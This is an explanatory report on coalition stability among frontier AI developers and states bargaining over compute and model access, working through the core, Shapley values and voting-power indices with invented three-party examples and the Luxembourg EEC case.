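# Coalition stability among frontier AI developers and states bargaining over compute and model access

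## Who is bargaining, over what, and what would a stable coalition be?

A coalition is stable if none of its members would do better by leaving. Economists and political scientists study stability with cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what each group of parties could achieve together and how its members might divide the proceeds. Stability matters for artificial intelligence because a few companies and governments control most of the chips, data centres and leading models, and others need their consent to use them.

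The parties are bargaining over compute and model access. Compute means the chips, data centres and electric power that developers use to train and run AI models. Model access means permission to use a model. It ranges from use of an online service that the provider can switch off to possession of a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which the holder can run on its own machines.

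### The parties and what they trade

The frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who holds and uses the world's AI chips, lists five in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (xAI until SpaceX bought it). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic primarily from Amazon and Google. The cloud companies depend in turn on chip firms. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Many of these companies have more than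 one role. Google trains its own models and rents machines to Anthropic, while SpaceX develops a rival model and rents capacity to both Google and Anthropic.

The United States government takes part mainly by deciding who may buy or rent American chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it licensed the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD accelerators to China, about a quarter of the number the companies had requested. The Russian technology site ixbt reported in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) that no licensed shipment had left by 11 May, and Nvidia has since stopped sending the chips concerned. Under a November 2026 rule on rented chips, a supplier needs a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months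 of AI Lead* describes the rule but leaves open whether the Commerce Department will enforce it.

China buys compute and supplies models. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most of its leading developers publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download them. American cloud companies help those models spread, so controlling the machines does not determine whose models run on them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips also gives Chinese models a platform.

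Middle powers are states with real AI assets that cannot individually match the United States or China. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, includes the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea among them. It attributes 73 cutting-edge models in 2024 to the United States and China and 13 to the rest of the world. Middle powers most need the bargaining to secure lasting access to models. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the provider of a closed model can restrict, degrade or end the service. Published weights reduce that danger, but they carry licence terms (Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military uses), and developers may stop publishing them.

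Rented compute can also be cut off. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026, after American officials expressed concern. A buyer that holds the chips or model weights itself is much harder to cut off. How easily a supplier can revoke access is therefore as much a part of the bargain as how much it supplies.

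### How compute is divided

Analysts usually express compute in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Estimates still differ depending on whether analysts count chips by location, owner or user.

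The newest national figures, from the October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, are based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. Of the AI compute supplied since 2022, 72 per cent has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from the same data that it reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but it relies more on weaker ones.

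Policy papers more often give an older division of 75 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for China and 5 per cent for the European Union. Abecassis and colleagues use it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses its US figure, and ECFR's figure of around 90 per cent for the United States and China combined matches it. These are not separate confirmations, because the Oxford and Carnegie papers both rely on Epoch AI's count of known computing clusters, which dates from May 2025 and is based on the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

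That count also covers only part of the world's computing power. Abecassis and colleagues put the American total in October 2025 at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI alone two months later is 1,743,000. The cluster shares apply worldwide only if the known clusters are typical of the rest. The customs estimate is a better guide to the current division of compute, though it too shows where chips went, not who uses them.

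China's share of compute is the hardest to estimate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 11 per cent, based on Epoch AI's ownership data and with chips measured by power consumption. Those data leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025; the median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that this makes up roughly a fifth of their supply and a third of what they can use to train the most advanced models.

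These differences in counting help explain why estimates of the American lead over China vary between five to one (the cluster count), seven to one (the customs data) and sixteen to one (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the last ratio as a lead in training compute. 80,000 Hours gives the same number for AI computing power in general, a much broader claim that the customs data do not support.

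The sources agree on the order of magnitude of middle powers' computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than the single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. They know of no major operational site in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

Companies rank very differently by ownership of compute than by use. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its newsletter rounds the share to about two-thirds. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, attribute over two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. If Epoch's 71 per cent is right, that would leave Meta and Oracle with some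 4 per cent between them. This is hard to believe, even if Meta rents some of its machines, because its AI laboratory alone was using close to 6 per cent of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

The picture by use, again for December 2025, comes from Epoch AI:

| Developer | Compute in use (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
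| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the first two is uncertain. The medians add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the Stanford total, so these five laboratories used a minority of AI compute. OpenAI, which ranks first in this table, would rank near the bottom of a table of chip owners. Any single measure of a developer's strength therefore depends on whether rented chips are counted for the developer that uses them or the company that owns them.

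### Coalitions, values and weights

A coalition is a set of parties that act together under an agreement. The grand coalition contains all the parties, and a bloc is a coalition that bargains with outsiders as one party. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is what its members can secure together without the others.

*Neural Payoff Machines* (2022), a paper on predicting how teams divide their gains, uses the standard definition of a cooperative game as a set of players and a function v that assigns a number to every possible coalition. That number is the coalition's total gain, and the function does not specify how the members share it. Three players can form seven coalitions, counting each player alone, and ten players can form 1,023.

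The standard form assumes transferable gains, meaning that members can divide the proceeds among themselves in any proportion. Commercial deals over compute come close to this, because companies can settle them in cash, shares or computing time. The assumption is weaker between states, because a government that fears losing a model in a crisis may not accept any sum of money for that risk. States do still trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. For example, ECFR describes the United States using its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

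A party's outside option is what it gets if it makes no agreement. A middle power that stays out of every partnership can buy access to closed models, adopt open ones or pay for a national developer, and Abecassis and colleagues judge all three options to be behind the frontier. A party will refuse any deal worse than its outside option, so a party with a weak outside option is poorly placed to hold out for better terms.

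Some agreements depend on whether the members reach a threshold. Each party has a weight, a number that represents its resources or votes, such as its share of compute. The quota is the total weight a coalition needs to decide, and a coalition that reaches it is a winning coalition. A vote in a council works this way. A training run that needs a minimum amount of compute is roughly similar, since partners who fall just short cannot carry it out.

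### Three parties, and why two are different

A small example makes these ideas concrete. Its numbers are invented and describe no real company or state. Parties A, B and C hold 5, 4 and 3 units of compute, and each coalition can obtain the following gain, in millions of dollars a year, say:

| Coalition | Units of compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 5, 4 or 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 9 | 90 |
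| A and C | 8 | 60 |
| B and C | 7 | 50 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 120 |

The table shows gains over the outside option, so a gain of 0 does not mean that a party on its own has nothing. Compute alone does not determine the gains. A and C together have eight-ninths of the compute of A and B but only two-thirds of the gain, as might happen if B had better engineers or a larger market. If a simple majority of the 12 units could decide some matter, the quota would be 7, so any two parties could win together but none could win alone.

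Suppose first that only A and B exist, so neither can find another partner. They have 90 to share if they agree and nothing if they don't. They may haggle for a long time over the split, but any division that gives both something is better for both than no deal.

C's arrival changes this, because any two parties can now make a deal that excludes the third. Suppose A and B agree on 45 each. C, who has nothing, can offer A 50 of the 60 that they can earn together and keep 10. A accepts, which leaves B with nothing. B can then offer C 20 of the 50 that those two can earn and keep 30. C accepts, because 20 is more than 10. A now has nothing and offers B 45 of their 90. B accepts, which restores the original deal. Each new deal made both of its parties better off, and no pair was safe from a competing offer.

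An agreement among all three might stop the circling, since 120 is more than any pair can earn, but this depends on its terms. If the parties divide the 120 equally, each gets 40, and none would leave alone because alone it would get 0. But A and B could leave together and take 45 each, so a stable agreement has to withstand joint departures as well as single ones. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions of the total gain that no subgroup could improve on by leaving.

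A model with only two rivals cannot show exclusion of this kind, and a model with many identical rivals can show that someone is left out but not why it is one party rather than another. Both simplifications are common in writing on AI races, and they remove the features that matter most to a small party facing two larger ones.

### Existing work on AI coalitions

Researchers have applied cooperative game theory to AI mainly to study software agents and payments. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies groups of agents built on language models and concentrates on Nash stability, which holds when no single agent wants to move to another coalition. The equal division of 120 is Nash stable but is not in the core.

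 The distinction matters for treaties and contracts too, because their penalties usually aim at the lone defector.

Another paper on software agents, *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), assumes that each additional agent contributes less as a coalition grows, because skills begin to overlap. Similarly, Party C in the example adds 60 when it joins A alone, but only 30 when it joins A and B. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses a variant of the core to pay the creators whose content an AI system draws on, so that no group of them has much reason to withdraw.

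The closest formal work to bargaining among states is *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a general framework for strategic scenarios. It counts a coalition as stable at a given point in a scenario when each member expects to do at least as well by staying as by leaving alone. The paper relates this definition to the core, but the definition does not cover two members leaving together, which is how the equal division in the example breaks down.

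Policy research, by contrast, names the parties but does not calculate what their coalitions are worth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue for a coalition of democracies, and their financial model compares the returns on data centres across countries. Abecassis and colleagues add up the compute, talent and data that a partnership of middle powers could pool, but do not estimate what each possible subgroup could achieve. None of these works calculates a core or a power index (a measure of how often a party turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it) for named AI developers or states, and it is uncertain whether anyone has published one. The shares of compute above could serve as weights in such a calculation, but the coalition values would still have to come from assumptions.

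## When would no subgroup gain by leaving?

The core contains the divisions that give every subgroup at least what it could earn by itself. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote about "final settlements" in 1881, and credits Donald Gillies with introducing it to game theory in 1959.

Let N be the grand coalition, and let x(S) be the total payment to the members of a coalition S. A division belongs to the core if

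x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The equation means the parties share out exactly what they earn together. If a coalition S receives less than its value v(S), its members can leave, earn v(S) and divide the extra so that each gains. Game theorists say such a coalition blocks the division.

### A test for three parties

With three parties that earn nothing alone, a short calculation shows whether the core contains any divisions at all. Let a, b and c be the payments to A, B and C. None of them can be negative, they must add up to v(N), and they must satisfy three conditions, one for each pair:

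- a + b ≥ v(AB)
- a + c ≥ v(AC)
- b + c ≥ v(BC)

Each party's payoff appears in two of the three conditions, so the left-hand sides add up to 2v(N). The three pair values therefore cannot sum to more than 2v(N). No single pair value can exceed v(N) either, because the third party would then have to accept a negative payoff.

A stable division exists whenever the values meet both requirements. Since a + b equals v(N) − c, the first condition means that C can receive at most v(N) − v(AB). A and B have limits of the same kind. If no pair value exceeds v(N), no limit is negative. If the pair values add up to no more than 2v(N), the limits add up to at least v(N), so the whole gain can be distributed without exceeding any of them.

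Bando, Hirai and colleagues (2026), in *Cores of 3-distant convex games*, give the same test and interpret it in terms of marginal contributions. A party's marginal contribution is the amount by which the total gain would fall if that party left, and the three contributions must add up to at least v(N). In the example from the previous section, where the pairs earn 90, 60 and 50 and all three parties together earn 120, the contributions are 70 for A, 60 for B and 30 for C. They add up to 160, so the core is not empty.

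The three-party test is a special case of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which covers any number of parties. Olga Bondareva proved it in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley independently in 1967. According to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), she used the duality theory of linear programming and he used the geometry of convex cones. In the theorem, each coalition has a fraction between 0 and 1, and for every party, the fractions of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The core is non-empty exactly when no such set of fractions makes the sum of each coalition's value times its fraction greater than v(N).

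Serrano suggests thinking of the fractions as shares of time. Suppose each party splits its effort equally between its two possible partners, so that every pair operates at half strength. In the example, the pairs would then earn 45, 30 and 25, a total of 100. The grand coalition earns more, at 120. If it earned less than 100, it could not pay all three pairs enough to stay.

Each coalition has its own condition, so more parties mean more conditions, but computers handle small games easily. In *On the closest balanced game*, Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026) solve a related and harder problem for 20 players in a few seconds. With five frontier developers, there would be only 31 coalition values to check, but no one knows what those values are.

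### How much can C obtain?

In the example, A can receive at most 70 in the core, B at most 60 and C at most 30. A division of 50, 45 and 25 is stable because each pair gets more than it could earn by leaving. A and B get 95 instead of 90, A and C get 75 instead of 60, and B and C get 70 instead of 50. The equal division fails because C's 40 exceeds its maximum of 30.

C's ceiling is 30, the total of 120 minus the 90 that A and B can earn without C. It therefore depends on how much A and B need C, and C's size matters only through its effect on that need. If A and B found a way to earn 110 as a pair while the total stayed at 120, C's ceiling would fall to 10, even though C had the same machines and added just as much when paired with A or B alone. If A and B could earn only 20 without C, its ceiling would be 100, even though C has the least compute of the three.

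A stable agreement can include a small party and give it nothing. C's lowest payment in the core is 0. Suppose A gets 65, B gets 55 and C gets 0. C cannot lure A away because the two can earn only 60 together, less than the 65 A already gets. C cannot lure B away either, because B and C can earn only 50 together, less than B's 55.

### A fair division can be unstable

The core gives C a range of 0 to 30 and no reason to prefer one point in it to another. The Shapley value, by contrast, assigns each party a single number. To calculate it, let the parties join one at a time, credit each with the amount it adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders. Three parties can join in six orders:

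| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 48.3 | 43.3 | 28.3 |

Shapley derived this rule from four requirements, which Serrano lists. The payments must add up to the total gain. Parties that contribute the same to every coalition must receive the same, and a party that contributes nothing must receive nothing. If two games are combined, each party's payment must equal the sum of its payments in the separate games. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Serrano treats it mainly as a standard of fairness and the core mainly as a prediction of what parties free to regroup would accept.

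In the example, no subgroup would gain by leaving under the Shapley division. A and B together receive 91.7, only 1.7 more than they could earn without C. The other two pairs would lose far more by leaving.

Suppose that cooperation among all three parties costs an extra 20, perhaps because three parties need more elaborate security than two, so that v(N) falls to 100 while the pair values stay the same. The ceilings drop to 50 for A, 40 for B and 10 for C. These add up to 100, so each party must receive its full ceiling, and the core shrinks to the single division 50, 40, 10. (A cost that fell equally on pairs and on the threesome would not lower the ceilings.) Garcia-Segador and colleagues cite a general result that only one division can satisfy the binding condition when it involves as many coalitions as there are parties, as it does here with three pairs and three parties.

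When the total is 100, the Shapley values are 41.7 for A, 36.7 for B and 21.7 for C. A and B would receive 78.3 between them but could earn 90 by leaving, so this division is outside the core. C's Shapley value is more than twice its ceiling of 10 because the average includes the orders in which C joins A alone and adds 60, or joins B alone and adds 50. Those contributions may be a good reason to give C a larger share, but A and B would still gain by leaving, because together they would lose only the 10 that C adds to their coalition.

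The same calculation for other totals, with the pair values unchanged, shows how C's position depends on the gain from full cooperation:

| Gain of all three | C's payment in the core | C's Shapley value | Is the Shapley division in the core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 to 60 | 38.3 | Yes |
| 120 | 0 to 30 | 28.3 | Yes |
| 105 | 5 to 15 | 23.3 | No |
| 100 | 10 | 21.7 | No |
| 94 | No stable division | 19.7 | No |

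The Shapley division leaves the core when the total falls below 117.5. C's guaranteed minimum rises as the total falls from 110 to 100, because A and B can no longer both receive enough to turn down C's offers unless C joins them and receives a share.

This kind of conflict between fairness and stability cannot arise in a convex game, where each party adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller coalition within it. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that the Shapley value of a convex game is the centre of gravity of the core's corner points, so it always lies in the core. The example would become convex at a total of 150. Below that, C adds less to A and B together than to A alone. Partners whose chips or skills overlap are likely to be in the same position, and they cannot rely on Shapley's result to guarantee that a fair division is stable.

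### When every pair can be outbid

With a total of 94, the three parties still earn more together than any pair can, but no division keeps them together. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives a symmetrical example in which each pair earns 0.75 and all three together earn 1. The pair values add up to 2.25, more than twice the total, so the core is empty even though full cooperation is the most productive arrangement.

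An empty core can also be a sign that the parties should not all work together. Garcia-Segador and colleagues describe four companies that could earn 32, 25, 27 and 16 separately and 100 as a group. The separate earnings already add up to 100, so each company must receive exactly what it could earn alone. The first three would then receive 84 in total, but they could earn 95 together without the fourth. They would be right to leave, because the total earned by all four companies would rise to 111, including the 16 the fourth would earn alone.

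When three parties divide a fixed prize by majority vote and any two of them form a majority, the core is always empty. Suppose A, B and C jointly own a data centre whose computing time is worth 120, and they allocate it by vote. With weights of 5, 4 and 3 and a quota of 7, any two can take everything, so each pair is worth 120, the same as the grand coalition. The pair values add up to 360, which exceeds the limit of 240, twice the grand coalition's value.

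No division lasts, because at least one party always receives something, and the other two can vote to take that share and split it. If A and B agree on 60 each, C can offer A 70 and keep 50. The party left out can always outbid the existing pair like this because it has nothing to lose. An agreement among all three could end the bidding in the earlier example, but it cannot here, because admitting the third party adds nothing to the prize.

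Unequal size alone does not stop subgroups from gaining by leaving. Serrano considers a parliament in which one party has 35 of the 100 seats and five others have 13 each. If the five small parties share the prize equally, each gets a fifth. The large party can then offer two of them a third each and keep a third for itself.

Raising the quota can solve this, but only by giving at least one party a veto. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) state in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* that when coalitions either win or lose, the core is non-empty only if at least one party belongs to every winning coalition. Such parties have a veto, and in the core they take the entire prize. If the owners of the data centre raise their quota from 7 to 8, B and C can no longer win together, so A gains a veto and the only stable division gives it all 120. At a quota of 10 or more, all three must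 agree, and every division that uses up the prize is stable. This protects the smallest party, but it also lets each of the others block any decision.

### Putting a price on instability

Some games with an empty core are close to stable, and others are far from it. Game theorists measure the distance by calculating the smallest penalty for leaving, or subsidy for staying, that would hold the grand coalition together.

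Suppose any group that leaves forfeits an amount ε. The least core is the set of divisions that are stable at the smallest ε for which a stable division exists. When the three parties earn 94 together, their pair values total 200, which is 12 above the limit of 188. A penalty of 4 on each of the three pairs closes the gap. The parties can then divide the 94 into 48, 38 and 8, which gives each pair 4 less than it could earn by leaving without a penalty.

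Bachrach and colleagues propose the cost of stability, the smallest outside payment that would stabilise the grand coalition. The outsider pays only if nobody leaves. In the same example the payment is 6, which raises the amount to be shared to 100 and lets the parties adopt the stable division of 50, 40 and 10.

For the majority vote over 120, the penalty would have to be 40 and the subsidy 60. That subsidy is half the prize, which matches the formula Bachrach and colleagues derive for equally weighted voters. In the game with a total of 94, the subsidy of 6 is less than 7 per cent of what the parties already earn. Both games have an empty core, but a modest grant might hold the coalition together in the game with a total of 94 and would do little in the majority vote.

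The subsidy needed to hold a coalition together can become very large as the number of parties grows. Bachrach and colleagues prove that, in games where two separate groups never lose by merging, the subsidy for n parties is at most (√n − 1) times what the grand coalition earns. This limit is about 73 per cent of those earnings for three parties and 200 per cent for nine. It is a worst case, and most coalitions would need less.

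Another difference is that the sponsor has to pay the subsidy of 6 for as long as it wants the coalition to last, whereas nobody pays the penalty of 4 if it keeps everyone in. But someone must have the power to impose the penalty on two parties that leave together. *Coalitional Games for Transmitter Cooperation in MIMO Multiple Access Channels* (2012) gives this power to a radio receiver, which can refuse to decode faster signals from transmitters that break away. The receiver has this power because every transmitter depends on it, but two governments or developers that leave a partnership may not depend on what remains of it.

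The penalty needed also depends on whether departing parties pay per head or per group. In the 94 example, a fee of 2 per head is enough, since a pair that leaves pays 4 in total. Three such fees add up to 6, the cost of stability. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) identifies this equivalence between per-member penalties and subsidies in games with an empty core. A negotiator who knows the necessary subsidy can therefore work out the matching exit fee per member.

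### What the core takes for granted

Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* that cooperative game theory usually presumes the parties can make fully binding contracts. Groups can still leave while the parties are negotiating or when an agreement comes up for renewal, and each group that makes a deal can count on its members to carry it out. Oracle's reported cancellation of its lease to Tencent shows how doubtful this assumption is for compute. If A suspects that C will not deliver, an offer from C is worth less to A than the number in the table, and a division outside the core may last because nobody trusts the alternative.

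For a division to be stable in practice, the parties must also know what each coalition could earn. At a total of 120, the Shapley division is stable because A and B receive 1.7 more than they could earn as a pair. If they overestimated their joint earnings by 2, they would leave and end up with less. The uncertainty about real developers is much larger, since even Epoch AI's estimates of their compute have wide ranges, and compute is only one of the things that determine a coalition's value.

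A third condition is that a coalition's value does not depend on what outsiders do. Garcia-Segador and colleagues define v(S) as the most that a coalition can guarantee itself whatever the other players do. Developers that compete for the same customers will rarely have such a fixed number, because A and B may earn much less if C joins a rival. The definition of the core then has to include a prediction of how outsiders will respond. Values can also change over time, so a division can be in the core when the parties sign and outside it a year later.

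Even when all these conditions hold, a non-empty core means only that an agreement among all the parties could last. It does not predict whether they will reach one or which coalition will form. Serrano focuses on the case in which the grand coalition forms and describes separate research on how bargaining might lead to it. In a model by Motty Perry and Philip Reny, any party can propose a deal to any group at any moment, and a group that accepts leaves with its deal. If every possible group has a non-empty core of its own, and the parties' strategies do not depend on the history of the talks, the model's outcomes are exactly those in the core.

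Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied different rules, under which every remaining party must accept a proposal and a party whose proposal fails may be excluded. The average outcome is the Shapley value, so with a total of 100, C could expect 21.7 under these rules but only 10 in the core. A and B do better in the core because they can leave together at any time, which Hart and Mas-Colell's rules do not allow. A small party can gain more from a rule that requires everyone's consent than from additional compute.

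Sometimes the parties have good reason to form several coalitions instead of one. Bachrach and colleagues extend the core to these cases by testing a division of the parties into coalitions together with the payments within each. Suppose a training run needs 5 units of compute, each completed run is worth the same, and a coalition can carry out only one run at a time. A has 5 units and can complete a run alone, while B and C can complete another with their combined 7. A grand coalition of all three would complete only one. The two separate coalitions are stable because A already has the full value of a run, so neither B nor C can offer it more.

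## How much influence does a small party's weight give it?

When A, B and C vote on the use of their jointly owned data centre, C casts 3 of the 12 votes. That does not give it a quarter of the influence, because a vote matters only when it changes the result. The two best-known power indices, Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf, measure how often a party's vote changes the result. Both depend on the quota as well as the weights.

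### Counting pivots and swings

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) adapted the Shapley value to voting bodies. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time. The party whose votes first bring the total up to the quota is pivotal, and a party's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. This is the Shapley value of a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

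For weights of 5, 4 and 3, the pivotal parties are:

| Order of joining | Quota 7 | Quota 8 | Quota 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B | B |
| A, C, B | C | C | B |
| B, A, C | A | A | A |
| B, C, A | C | A | A |
| C, A, B | A | A | B |
| C, B, A | B | A | A |

With a quota of 7, the second party to join is always pivotal, so each party has an index of 1/3. At 8, B and C cannot win without A. A is pivotal in four of the six joining orders, so its index is 2/3, while B and C have 1/6 each. At 9, C is never pivotal, and A and B have 1/2 each. C is then a dummy player, a party whose joining never changes whether a coalition wins.

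The Banzhaf index ignores the order in which parties join. A party has a swing in each winning coalition that would lose if the party left, and its index is its share of all the swings. At a quota of 7, every pair needs both its members and the grand coalition can spare any one of them, so each party has two swings. At 8, the winning pairs are A with B and A with C. Each pair needs both its members, while the grand coalition needs only A, so A has three swings and the others have one each. At 9, both winning coalitions need A and B but not C, so C has no swings.

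| Quota | Winning coalitions | Shapley–Shubik (A, B, C) | Banzhaf (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 8 | AB, AC, ABC | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 9 | AB, ABC | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 10 to 12 | ABC | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The indices differ at a quota of 8 because they weight the coalitions differently. Both start from the same sum for a party i:

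Σ p(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and the bracket equals 1 when i turns S from losing into winning. For Shapley–Shubik, p(S) is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where n is the number of parties and s the number in S. For Banzhaf, p(S) is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for every coalition, and dividing each party's result by the total for all parties gives the index. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains that the Banzhaf calculation treats all coalitions as equally likely, while the Shapley–Shubik calculation treats all coalition sizes as equally likely.

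The decision rule alone can therefore deprive C of all influence. Raising the quota from 8 to 9 does this without changing anyone's compute, and raising it from 9 to 10 gives C a veto. Small differences in weight may also have no effect on influence. B has a third more compute than C, yet their votes have equal influence at quotas of 7 and 8.

### A vote that could not matter

The standard example of a dummy player is Luxembourg in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958, its Council of Ministers gave four votes each to Germany, France and Italy, two each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because all their weights were even.

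*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) describes this case using a measure that Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and John Banzhaf later reinvented. Penrose's measure is the Banzhaf sum before the final division. It gives the probability that a party's vote is decisive if all the others vote yes or no at random. The three large states each scored 5/16, Belgium and the Netherlands 3/16 each, and Luxembourg 0. Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible divisions of the Council by luck, so a record of agreeing with the outcome is poor evidence of influence.

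Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973. The four large states now had 10 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5, Denmark and Ireland 3, and Luxembourg 2, with a quota of 41 out of 58. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent, but its vote could now be decisive. This happened when the other states in favour had exactly 40 votes, which meant they were either only the four large states, or only three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. These are 5 of the 256 ways in which the other eight could vote, so Luxembourg's score on Penrose's measure rose from 0 to about 0.02.

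When Greece joined in 1981, Luxembourg's score rose again, to 0.051, the same as that of Denmark and Ireland, which had three votes each. Brams and Affuso (1976), in *Power and size*, call such a gain the paradox of new members. Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains mostly to blunders in allocating the weights. Its score fell back to 0.02 when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, though it had two votes throughout.

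The textbook account leaves out several other rules. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* points out that 12 votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. Otherwise, four of the six states also had to agree, so Luxembourg could be the fourth if the three large ones were in favour. Until the end of 1965, every member also had a veto. France boycotted the Council that year, and the compromise that followed in 1966 gave each member an informal veto where its vital interests were at stake. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the talks and proposed the compromise, a contribution that no power index would measure.

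Luxembourg also had close partners in Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had settled their position by majority and then cast their five votes together, Luxembourg would have decided the bloc's position whenever the other two disagreed. Each would have had a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.1. Belgium and the Netherlands had 0.15 each when they voted separately, so Luxembourg's gain would have come entirely from them. On Penrose's measure, nobody would have lost. Each of the three partners would have scored 3/16, and each large state would have risen from 5/16 to 6/16.

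These results differ because Shapley–Shubik indices always add up to 1 and Penrose scores do not. Felsenthal and Machover trace the difference to two ideas of power. One is a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide, and the other is its influence over whether a proposal passes. Computing time is such a prize, since B cannot use an hour that A uses. A common security standard for model weights affects everyone however they voted, so the second idea applies.

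### What a veto protects

At a quota of 8, only A has a veto, and it needs just one of B and C to join it. If B asks for 20 of the 120 that the data centre's computing time is worth, C can offer to join for 10, and B can reply by asking for 5. The core, as the previous section found, gives all 120 to A. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) models the bargaining itself and also finds that members without a veto earn nothing in every equilibrium. The Shapley–Shubik indices of B and C, which are 1/6 each, suggest instead that each could expect 20.

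Raising the quota to 10 protects C from this because A and B can no longer choose a partner that demands less. Unlike a veto, which works however the others vote, proportional votes give C influence only when the others happen to be divided in the right way. A new quota, a new member or a pact between A and B can remove that influence.

Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, provided a way to measure the cost of this protection. He separated a member's power to prevent action from its power to initiate it, and also measured the ability of the whole body to act. In the example, if each party votes yes or no at random:

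| Quota | Chance that a proposal passes | C's power to prevent | C's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 12 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/7 |

The power to prevent is the chance that a successful proposal would have failed without C's vote. The power to initiate is the chance that C could have made a failed proposal pass by changing its vote. If C has a veto, it can block any proposal but has little power to get one passed. Coleman found that the United Nations Security Council's structure had nearly immobilised it from the beginning.

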